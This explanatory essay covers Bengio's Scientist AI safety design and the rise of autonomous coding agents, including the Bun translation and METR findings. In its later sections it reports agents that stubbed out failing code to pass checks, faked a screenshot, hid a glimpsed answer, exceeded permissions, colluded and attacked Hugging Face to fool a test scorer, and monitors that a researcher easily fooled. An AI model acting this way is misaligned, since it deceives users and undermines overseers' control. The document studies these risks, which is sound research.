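For example, a mechanic asks how fast a battery can charge, and the answer would raise the chance of a fatal fire from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. Δ is then 0.69. With a threshold of 0.1, which allows the odds of harm to rise by about 10%, the mechanic gets no answer. A rise from one in a billion to two in a billion also gives 0.69, so the rule can be very strict about tiny risks. It also assumes that silence is safe. If the mechanic asks how to put out a battery fire, silence may be more dangerous than answering, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

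Small permitted increases could also add up. If 100 answers each add 0.09, just under the threshold, the total is 9, which multiplies the odds of a fire by about 8,000. The proposal therefore sets a second limit, A_safe, for everything the system releases over its deployment. Developers would have to check or assume that even a perfect predictor would stay within this limit, because the rule for single answers does not guarantee it.

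### Training without consequences

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train an agent. The system acts, the world responds, and the reward depends on the response, so training strengthens whatever behavior changes the world in ways that earn reward. Training for Scientist AI instead adjusts a network's internal numbers until its predictions fit a fixed set of past records. Persuading a bus company to park in the shade cannot change a temperature recorded in 2024, so skill at persuasion would not improve the network's fit to those records.

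Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. The training process must never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause once people use them. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects, and the guardrail depends on these forecasts.

The rule excludes some ordinary engineering practices. Suppose developers lend two versions of the predictor to bus companies for a year. Version A's answers happen to scare the companies into parking their oldest buses, whose failures are the hardest to predict. With only easier cases left, version A gets 98% of its forecasts right, against 95% for version B. Developers who kept version A for its accuracy would be selecting it for its influence, even if they never noticed the parked buses. The rule requires them to compare the versions on the fixed records instead. They may add the year's events to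 a larger dataset for a later predictor, but only as further observations to explain.

A company that keeps whichever predictor sells best also breaks the rule, because it is rewarding consequences, however carefully it wrote the training code. Competition could therefore undo the safeguard without anyone deciding to abandon it.

The rule also has a mathematical form, based on symmetry. In one example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. Before each step, the predictor announces the probability of "up". Any probability it announces between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true one, so every announcement in that range is accurate. The predictor could therefore steer the number towards +10 without ever making a bad forecast, by announcing 3/4 whenever the number is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

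Swapping "up" and "down" throughout the future turns the same predictor into one that steers towards −10. Consequence-invariant training must treat the two predictors alike, so it cannot favour the one that steers towards +10. A predictor that is unchanged by the swap must give a probability of 1/2 at zero, and must lean downwards at +5 as far as it leans upwards at −5. Such a predictor can't steer towards +10, but it can steer towards zero, because the symmetry doesn't rule out goals that the swap leaves unchanged.

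Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry. When a forecast can change what it predicts, their predictor treats each released answer as an outside intervention. If several answers would be self-fulfilling, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit, audited criteria. The 2025 outline also allows questions about a world in which nobody reads the answer, which is the idea behind counterfactual oracles.

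### The safety bound

Even if training doesn't reward steering, it could produce a harmful predictor by accident, particularly before the predictor gets close to the posterior. The theorem in the 2026 paper limits the probability of this. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm *H* by more than A_safe. To do that, it must underestimate harm often enough, and in the right places, that the guardrail lets a harmful course of events continue.

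The theorem sorts all possible predictors into bands according to their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band among networks with random starting values, before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. Then

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

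The proof begins with each band, where the fraction of dangerous predictors after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is the average of these fractions, weighted by how often training lands in each band, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

Suppose R_shell is one in a billion.

| C_bad | Upper limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | One in a billion |
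| 1,000 | One in a million |
| 100 million | One in ten |
| 1 billion | 1, which excludes nothing |

So the guarantee depends on both numbers. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice, but they argue that both are small.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harm is severe damage to 100 healthy users. Each user's decline would involve about 100 critical moments at which the guardrail wrongly judges a reply safe, for a total of 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

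That figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. Real mistakes often share a cause. A predictor that wrongly treated flattery as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 moments, and if one predictor in 100 had that flaw, the dangerous fraction would be close to one in 100. Dangerous predictors may also not be rare if the errors that make them dangerous barely increase the loss, a related problem acknowledged in the paper's appendix.

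C_bad may be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal that favors dangerous predictors. Training could concentrate on them only if they happened to be linked to something it does respond to, such as accuracy or coherence. This argument is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C_bad and does not derive one.

Experiments could more easily undermine these assumptions than support them. Researchers could train many small predictors, search for dangerous ones within a narrow band of loss, and reject a proposed value of R_shell if they found too many. Finding none would prove little, because random networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't estimate the fraction of dangerous predictors in the most accurate bands by drawing networks at random.

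A weaker result does not require the premise about C_bad. With unlimited computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and is then as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This result does not apply to a predictor whose training has ended after using finite computing power.

Several problems lie outside the guarantee altogether:

- Misuse. An honest predictor could tell an arsonist which electrolyte burns hottest.
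- Honest error. If nobody has records of five-year-old batteries, the posterior itself may be badly wrong about them.
- Agentic scaffolds, which use the predictor's answers to pursue a goal.
- Several predictors that interact. The theorem covers only one.
- The labelling of text. The paper sets out what the labels must achieve but gives no finished method for producing them.

The last gap looks harder to close than it sounds, because most measurements reach a dataset as somebody's report. A temperature in a supplier's spreadsheet could count as a fact or as a claim, and a program that labelled it a fact would let the supplier's interests influence the training data again.

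### Hidden optimisers

A network that forecasts fires, markets and the behaviour of engineers might contain an inner optimiser with its own goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that this is unlikely because the prior favours short explanations, so every additional bit needed to describe a hidden agenda halves its starting probability. Planning a takeover would also use computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions. This is close to Drexler's argument that selection removes useless activity, and it has the same gap, because neither argument rules out an internal search that improves predictions.

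The design adds two further obstacles to hidden planning. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, so a hidden planner would have to work out its situation and plan afresh from the wording of each question. The explainer must also put its hidden causes into words, and training penalises explanations whose steps don't support their conclusions. But Bengio and colleagues accept that a network may contain knowledge that never appears in its explanations. In that case they rely on the bound, because even a hidden optimiser would need a long series of coordinated errors to cause harm despite the guardrail.

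Training on a fixed dataset doesn't reward an inner optimiser for influencing the world, but it also doesn't penalise one that predicts well throughout training and misbehaves only afterwards. To switch its behaviour like this, the network would need some way to tell training from use.

An experiment on existing language models by LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, suggests that such a signal may be available. Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero's researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text. In some trials they blanked out part of the activity, imitating dropout, a technique used in training. In others they added random noise, as developers sometimes do when a model is in use. They then asked the model which sentence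 it had been processing when they disturbed its activity.

Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, could all locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell dropout from noise. Qwen3-32B could do this to some extent without examples, and did better when the disturbance was stronger. The researchers suggest that a model might use such differences to recognise that it is being trained, whatever text it is reading. They have not shown that any model does so to deceive its developers.

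This is the only experiment on LawZero's research list as of late November 2026. The list also includes the 2025 outline and a non-technical overview, but no trained Scientist AI, and the 2026 paper reports no experiments. So the evidence that the design would work consists of arguments and proofs, whereas AlphaEvolve has a record of results.

### Whether it could compete

Another objection is that useful AI systems have to run experiments, look things up and change course, so a system that only answers questions might lose to one that does all this. Bengio and colleagues respond by assigning these actions to the scaffold, which may search a database or run a simulation, label any new documents, and then give the results to the predictor as further context. If a trained component chooses which tools to use, it should be scored on how much the results improve the prediction, and never on what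 they cause in the world.

They also argue that the predictor need not know less than a language model. Labelling adds information to a text and removes none, so someone could in principle recover ordinary next-word predictions by asking the predictor for the probability that a text continues with each possible word. This shows that nothing in the design keeps the predictor below a language model's level, but it doesn't show how much computing the predictor would need to reach that level.

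In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) use "safety tax" to mean what a developer gives up, usually performance, to make a system safe. The higher the tax, the more developers will refuse to accept it. Scientist AI's tax could be high, because the long-term plan is to train the system from scratch instead of starting from a language model. Dung and Mai think it conceivable that developers could fit the approach into their existing training process, but say that finding out would take substantial research.

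The 2025 outline includes a first step that needs fewer resources, which is to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail. This guardrail would be ready sooner, but it would lack the design's main advantage, because the underlying model has already learned by imitating people.

### Filtering one model with another

Bengio and colleagues also want to use the predictor as a guardrail for other AI systems, including agents. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that there are limits on what any such guardrail can do as a filter outside the model.

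One result shows that when filters that screen requests run much faster than the model they protect, some models will respond to harmful requests that no such filter can tell from innocent ones. The proof works by hiding a harmful instruction inside a puzzle that the model has enough computing time to solve but the filter does not. Another result shows that in some situations a model can give harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

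Ball and colleagues apply this to Scientist AI. The 2025 outline requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards, so they ask why anyone would use the untrusted system at all. They also consider using one Scientist AI to propose experiments and a stronger one to check them. The checker is unnecessary if the first is trustworthy, and may miss something if it is not.

The theorems show that no filter can make certain models safe, including some built to defeat filters. They do not show that a particular AI battery designer is one of those models. They also apply only to filters that let most innocent requests through, so they do not cover a guardrail that refuses whatever it cannot assess. Such a guardrail would refuse many good designs, but that may be acceptable in engineering, where a customer can insist on designs that come with a proof or a test, as Google's chip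 designers did with AlphaEvolve's circuit.

An untrusted designer may also be worth keeping, because judging one battery may take far less computing than searching through a million. A trusted predictor could check the final candidates from a search that it would be too slow to carry out. Ball and colleagues make the stronger point that sometimes the only way to learn how harmful an action is may be to carry it out. For a battery, somebody has to build a cell and heat it. They conclude that agency is needed, but a technician can do the heating without giving the predictor any goals.

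### Designing a battery

As an evaluator, the predictor could estimate each electrolyte's chance of lasting ten years and of catching fire, and give the uncertainty of each estimate. It could also help choose the next experiment. Suppose a series of fires has two equally likely explanations, a bad electrolyte or a bad separator (the sheet that keeps the two sides of a cell apart). Heating a cell with a new separator would cause a fire with probability 0.9 if the electrolyte is to blame and 0.1 if the separator is. On average, this test provides 0.53 bits of information, about half of the one bit needed to settle the question. A test with the same chance of a fire under both explanations provides no information about which is right.

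*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a separate generator that suggests more informative experiments more often. People or simulators carry them out, and the results go into the dataset. The guardrail is still necessary because a very informative experiment might also be dangerous, such as overcharging every bus in a full depot.

In a long search, recipes whose dangers the predictor had missed would rise to the top of the ranking, as with Drexler's approval models. The safety bound applies to harm that requires many coordinated mistakes, so it does not cover a flammable recipe that gets through because of a single mistake, as might happen here.

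The bus company may also want a system that does more than give advice. Its programmers could write a scaffold like this:

1. Ask a generator for 500 electrolyte recipes.
2. Ask the predictor how long each would last and how likely it is to catch fire.
3. Discard every recipe with a fire risk above one in a million.
4. Order the ingredients for the best one and send them to a laboratory.
5. Add the test results to the next round of questions, and repeat until a cell survives 3,000 charges.

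The whole system is now an agent, because it spends money and keeps going until the world matches a target, although the predictor inside it still only estimates probabilities. Bengio and colleagues accept that a complete system may be an agent even if its predictor is not. The advantage is that the goal is written in step 5, where anybody who reads code can find it, whereas an agent that learned its goal in training has no such line to change. An engineer who worries that no cell will ever survive 3,000 charges can change step 5 to "repeat ten times".

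Lu and Bengio describe the same arrangement for software. A scaffold proposes a patch, and the predictor estimates whether it will repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. Fixed thresholds then determine whether the patch is applied, sent to a person for approval or blocked. Lu and Bengio treat Scientist AI as one layer among several, along with limits on what the scaffold can access, independent checks and monitoring that the agent cannot detect.

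How much of the system people can read depends on the generator in step 1. If it is a simple program that mixes known ingredients, they can read everything except the predictor. If it is a language model that plans its own research, some of the system's aims may be inside that model, and the company has to rely on the guardrail to catch a bad recipe. Readable code is also easy to change, so a programmer under deadline pressure could simply delete step 3.

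## Coding assistants that became agents

Readable scaffolds and honest predictors help only if people choose to build design tools that way. AI has gone further in software than in any other field of engineering design, so software is the best place to test the economic claim that people will build their design tools as agents whether or not they have to. Programs also suit automated design unusually well, because nobody has to cast or assemble anything and a computer can often test a new version within minutes.

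Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, predicted the outcome in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argues that agents will displace tools because agents don't have to wait for people and because the freedom to act makes a system more intelligent.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose an AI tool spends ten minutes writing a change to a program, and a programmer spends another ten minutes reading and installing it. Making the tool faster helps less and less, by a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

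1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Here *p* is 0.5, so even an infinitely fast tool would only double the speed. Removing the programmer has the opposite pattern, because it saves more as the tool improves.

| Tool's time per change | Total with the programmer | Total without | Gain from removing the programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 11 times |
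| 6 seconds | 10.1 minutes | 6 seconds | 101 times |

A company in the last row might accept an agent that writes somewhat worse code than a programmer using the tool would. Armstrong made a similar point that the best plan may hand control to the tool.

Human involvement may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked among moves the program suggested. According to Branwen, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games from around 2007.

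Branwen adds that a product can become an agent through the way its owner improves it. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It then switched to reinforcement learning, which also takes account of what viewers do afterwards. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, because the system could "lead the users toward a different state". Branwen thinks even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, may be a "secret agent". Google presumably tests versions on drivers and keeps those that increase use. If so, the company is selecting the program for its effects on people, which the training rule for Scientist AI forbids.

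### Choosing what to learn and compute

Branwen's second argument is that a system learns faster if it can choose its own data, decide how long to work on each problem and run its own experiments.

Debugging is a good example. Suppose a program worked before a series of 1,024 changes and fails after them, and somebody wants to find the change that broke it. A system that must list its tests in advance has to test all 1,023 versions in between to be sure of finding it. A system that can choose each test after seeing the last result needs only ten. It starts with the middle version. If that version works, the fault came later, and if it fails, the fault came earlier, so each test halves the range.

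Training works in a similar way. AlphaGo's first networks learned by predicting moves in human games. The program then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it reached positions that no human game had contained. Experts rarely make terrible mistakes, so records of their behaviour rarely show how to recover from one. Genewein and colleagues expect that AI developers who run short of good data may train AI systems on those systems' own interactions, in simulations and in the real world.

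Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, and then it is a tool. The proof depends on the agent having enough experience to learn when not to act. It also compares only performance, and people worry about agents because they can act.

The argument shows that capable systems will make many choices, but Branwen counts almost any choice as an action, including which part of a sentence a network gives most weight to. The search for the faulty change picks its own experiments, but its only aim is to find the fault. AlphaEvolve devotes more computing to promising programs without trying to change anything outside its database. So a design tool could have most of these advantages without pursuing goals in the world. The advantages that need wider access are harder to separate from the risks. A coding system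 that can install software, search the internet and run what it writes will learn more about why a program fails, but it can also do more damage.

### Why people might keep the decisions

Drexler argues in his 2019 report that AGI agents "offer no compelling value", because customers want specific services, such as having a car driven or a theorem proved, and no single service needs every ability an AI system could have. If AI can develop new services on demand, a company can have all of them without building one agent that does everything. Branwen could accept this, since a firm that replaces its programmers with a narrow coding agent has still replaced a tool with an agent.

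Drexler gives a more useful answer to the problem of delay by distinguishing three ways for people to be involved in research and development. They can participate by doing some of the steps, which may delay the rest, guide the work by setting objectives and judging results, or monitor it and intervene when something looks wrong. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the loop, so the loop need not wait for them. Drexler makes this argument for basic AI research, whose products don't act on the world directly, and says that developing applications raises different risks.

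Drexler also separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. He expects people to hand control to machines where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence or financial trading. Strategy depends more on quality than on speed. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one on instinct. The chosen strategy can include fast responses, as American nuclear plans do. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out, at least while they lack strong confidence that AI systems would make the choices they want.

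Drexler and Branwen agree about high-speed trading but disagree about how much other work is like it. Software development provides some evidence on this.

### From finishing lines to finishing projects

GitHub, which hosts software projects, previewed its Copilot assistant in June 2021. Copilot was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since it suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed and the programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion. By 2025, programmers were also using coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which read a project's files, edit them, run the program and try again if it fails. Programmers using these agents could approve a finished change instead of each line.

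The time horizon is the usual measure of what such agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. METR estimates it from more than a hundred software tasks. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour is expected to succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert an hour, although the agent may need only a few minutes.

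The best models of early 2025 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by January 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Soon afterwards, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the best agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. In one test, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its code. Agents did much worse when the work required strategic judgement or a good model of an opponent.

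Easy checking matters because errors build up over a series of tasks. If an agent succeeds half the time at a five-hour task, and a project consists of four such tasks in a row, the agent has a one in 16 chance of getting all four right at the first attempt. If a test reveals each failure, the agent can repeat the failed task, and it needs eight attempts on average to finish all four.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

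*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the longest projects of this kind. Jarred Sumner created Bun, which runs JavaScript programs and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Bun was 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig, and mistakes in handling memory kept causing leaks and crashes. The Rust language rules out many such mistakes before a program can run. Sumner estimated that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, so nobody had planned to do it. In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude working at once translated it in 11 days, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a version of Claude that was unreleased at the time.

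| Stage | What the agents did | What Sumner did |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Wrote a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust | Discussed the patterns for three hours and read the guide |
| Translation | Translated 1,448 files | Tried three files first, then changed the instructions when agents disrupted each other's work |
| Compiling | Fixed about 16,000 errors | Banned a workaround that hid errors |
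| Testing | Repaired the program until every test passed | Checked that the tests were really running, tried the program and accepted it |

In each stage, one agent wrote a piece of code and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and they were instructed to assume the change was wrong. Drexler recommends critics with different histories, whereas these were copies of one model. They still caught serious memory errors in code that looked plausible.

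The workaround appeared when Sumner told the agents to make every part of the program compile, which means passing the checks Rust makes before a program can run. Some agents replaced the functions that failed with empty stand-ins and added long comments to justify this. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

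Sumner read a good deal of the code but couldn't have read all of it closely. The change added 1,009,272 lines, which at ten seconds a line would take about 350 eight-hour days to read, far longer than the project took. Sumner relied instead on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, and when something went wrong, corrected the process that produced the code. In Drexler's terms, Sumner gave up most of the participation and kept the guidance and monitoring.

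The tests missed some faults. Sumner counts 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since repaired. In one, an agent had left a temporary number in the code, which cut how many long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. No test exceeded the new limit, but some customers' projects did. The new version also fixes 128 faults in the old one.

A translation is also easy to supervise. The old program specifies almost everything the new one should do, as the old circuit did for AlphaEvolve's chip design, and Sumner had personally written the first version of the old program. Someone who asks agents for an entirely new program has neither advantage.

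The project supports Branwen on the small decisions, since a programmer in 2021 approved each line and Sumner, five years later, approved a million at once. But Sumner still decided to attempt the translation, chose the method and decided when to accept the result, which supports Drexler on the large decisions. Amdahl's law helps to explain both. Suppose the decisions that only Sumner could make held up the work for ten of the project's 264 hours. Handing them to an agent would have shortened the project by less than 4%, which is a weak reason to give up control. But if later agents can do everything else in ten hours, the same decisions will take half the total time, and the company could double its speed by removing them. Drexler's prediction that people keep the strategic decisions might then hold only nominally, as fewer and fewer decisions count as strategic.

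### Improper means and lasting goals

Coding agents have all three abilities in the classic agent-risk pattern. They model the systems they work on, plan over many steps, and communicate with people and other agents. They are also agents by the definition used here, because they choose actions for their effects on a computer system. The remaining question is whether they have goals of their own.

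A programmer might ask an agent to make a slow program faster. One agent might return memorised answers to the speed test. Another might make the program faster but also leave itself a hidden way back into the computer, for a purpose unrelated to the request. The first agent cheats on its assigned task. Only the second has a lasting goal and fits the classic pattern, although either could do serious damage.

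The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored the models. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the tasks, or to appear to finish them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

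According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, 16% of the apparently successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. One agent produced a fake screenshot of a web application as proof that it had built one. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to an estimation problem and widened its stated margin of error so that its answer wouldn't look suspiciously precise. Both agents concealed what they had done, so they can't simply have misunderstood the instructions, but the concealment served the task they were working on.

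METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of the cases combined overreach with deception. METR collected the cases from published reports, its own tests and private reports by companies, so the list shows that agents sometimes do this, but not how often.

METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions. For hard tasks, the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning, which monitors can read. But the monitors varied in quality. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. They would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

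The lack of evidence for lasting goals is less reassuring if agents could have hidden them. METR thought that agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have kept a large one hidden from an active investigation. The agents were also fairly poor at stealth. An agent with long-term plans would therefore probably have left traces, so the absence of traces is some evidence that the agents had no such plans. That evidence will weaken as agents improve, which METR expected to happen within months.

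A much larger incident followed in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a test of hacking skill, had worked out how to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer.

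That motive is still a form of cheating at an assigned task. But some agents took a serious risk of failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do. Helping fellow agents seems to have become an aim in itself, at least for the few days the incident lasted. Although that aim is still far from a plan for lasting power, nobody assigned it to them.

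### Two readings of the same agents

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler treats the rise of coding agents as support for his view. He describes intelligence as a resource that people organise into workflows, and thinks that the systems the industry calls "agentic" mostly do bounded tasks. Evolution made survival a condition of everything else an animal does, whereas developers select models for performing tasks, and a model's survival is not part of the training objective. Models can represent goals and act on them, but he thinks they learn this as a skill to apply to whatever task they receive.

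The safe large project he pictures resembles a human institution. Several systems propose plans, people choose one with the help of AI critics, other systems carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets, and monitors report problems so that people can revise the plan. The translation of Bun came close to this. Its agents worked through lists of errors and finished when the lists were empty. Sumner's team used the operating system to cap the agents' memory and processor time after finding that instructions alone were not enough. The agents' behaviour changed when Sumner changed their instructions, whereas an agent with a lasting goal would have had a reason to resist or evade the change.

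Soares and Yudkowsky offer the other reading. They expect training for success at long tasks to produce systems that keep pushing towards a target and treat restrictions as obstacles. METR's finding fits this well, because agents overreached most when the tasks were hard. The main model in the July incident was an unreleased one that OpenAI describes as "highly-persistent". Developers want persistence, since an agent that gives up at the first error can't translate half a million lines of code, but persistence can also keep an agent working on a task that has no legitimate solution. In July, many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that an oversight had made impossible.

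Both readings can explain the empty stand-ins in Bun. Drexler would see them as a fault in the specification, which one new sentence fixed. Soares might see them as an early sign of a system that aims to pass the check whatever its users want, in which case the new sentence only pushed it towards a different way of passing.

The July incident is harder to reconcile with Drexler's view. He writes that bounded tasks don't give rise to convergent instrumental goals, but each of these agents had a bounded task, and together they sought information, access and allies because these would help with their tasks. His argument about collusion still holds in a weaker form, because these agents had similar aims instead of opposed roles, and the barriers between them failed. The incident therefore doesn't refute the architecture he recommends, but it does suggest that agents can collude without a common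 long-term goal, and that a company can't assume it has built that architecture just because it intended to.

The cheating is even harder to explain for anyone who thinks that lasting goals must already be present. The agents put enormous effort into the score of a single test, which would be odd for a system that wanted power over the world. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, where the two readings differ most. One way to test the readings would be to train agents with full marks for honestly reporting failure, then give them impossible tasks. If the cheating stopped, even on kinds of task that the training had never covered, it was probably a response to badly designed rewards. If it continued on unfamiliar tasks, the agents would seem to have acquired a more general drive to succeed.

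### The price of an honest failure

Branwen accepts that regulation or fear of a rare disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to remain. A company that adopts agents could still require them to report failure when they can't finish a task within the rules.

Such a rule would have required an agent working on Bun to report that a function would not compile instead of replacing it with an empty one. Sumner got roughly the same result by having other agents reject the stand-ins, which added a few hours. That was a minor drawback for a project that would otherwise have taken a year. It would be more serious for a company whose rival's agents finish the same job on the same day, and whose customers can't tell whether a reported failure reflects honesty or a weaker product.
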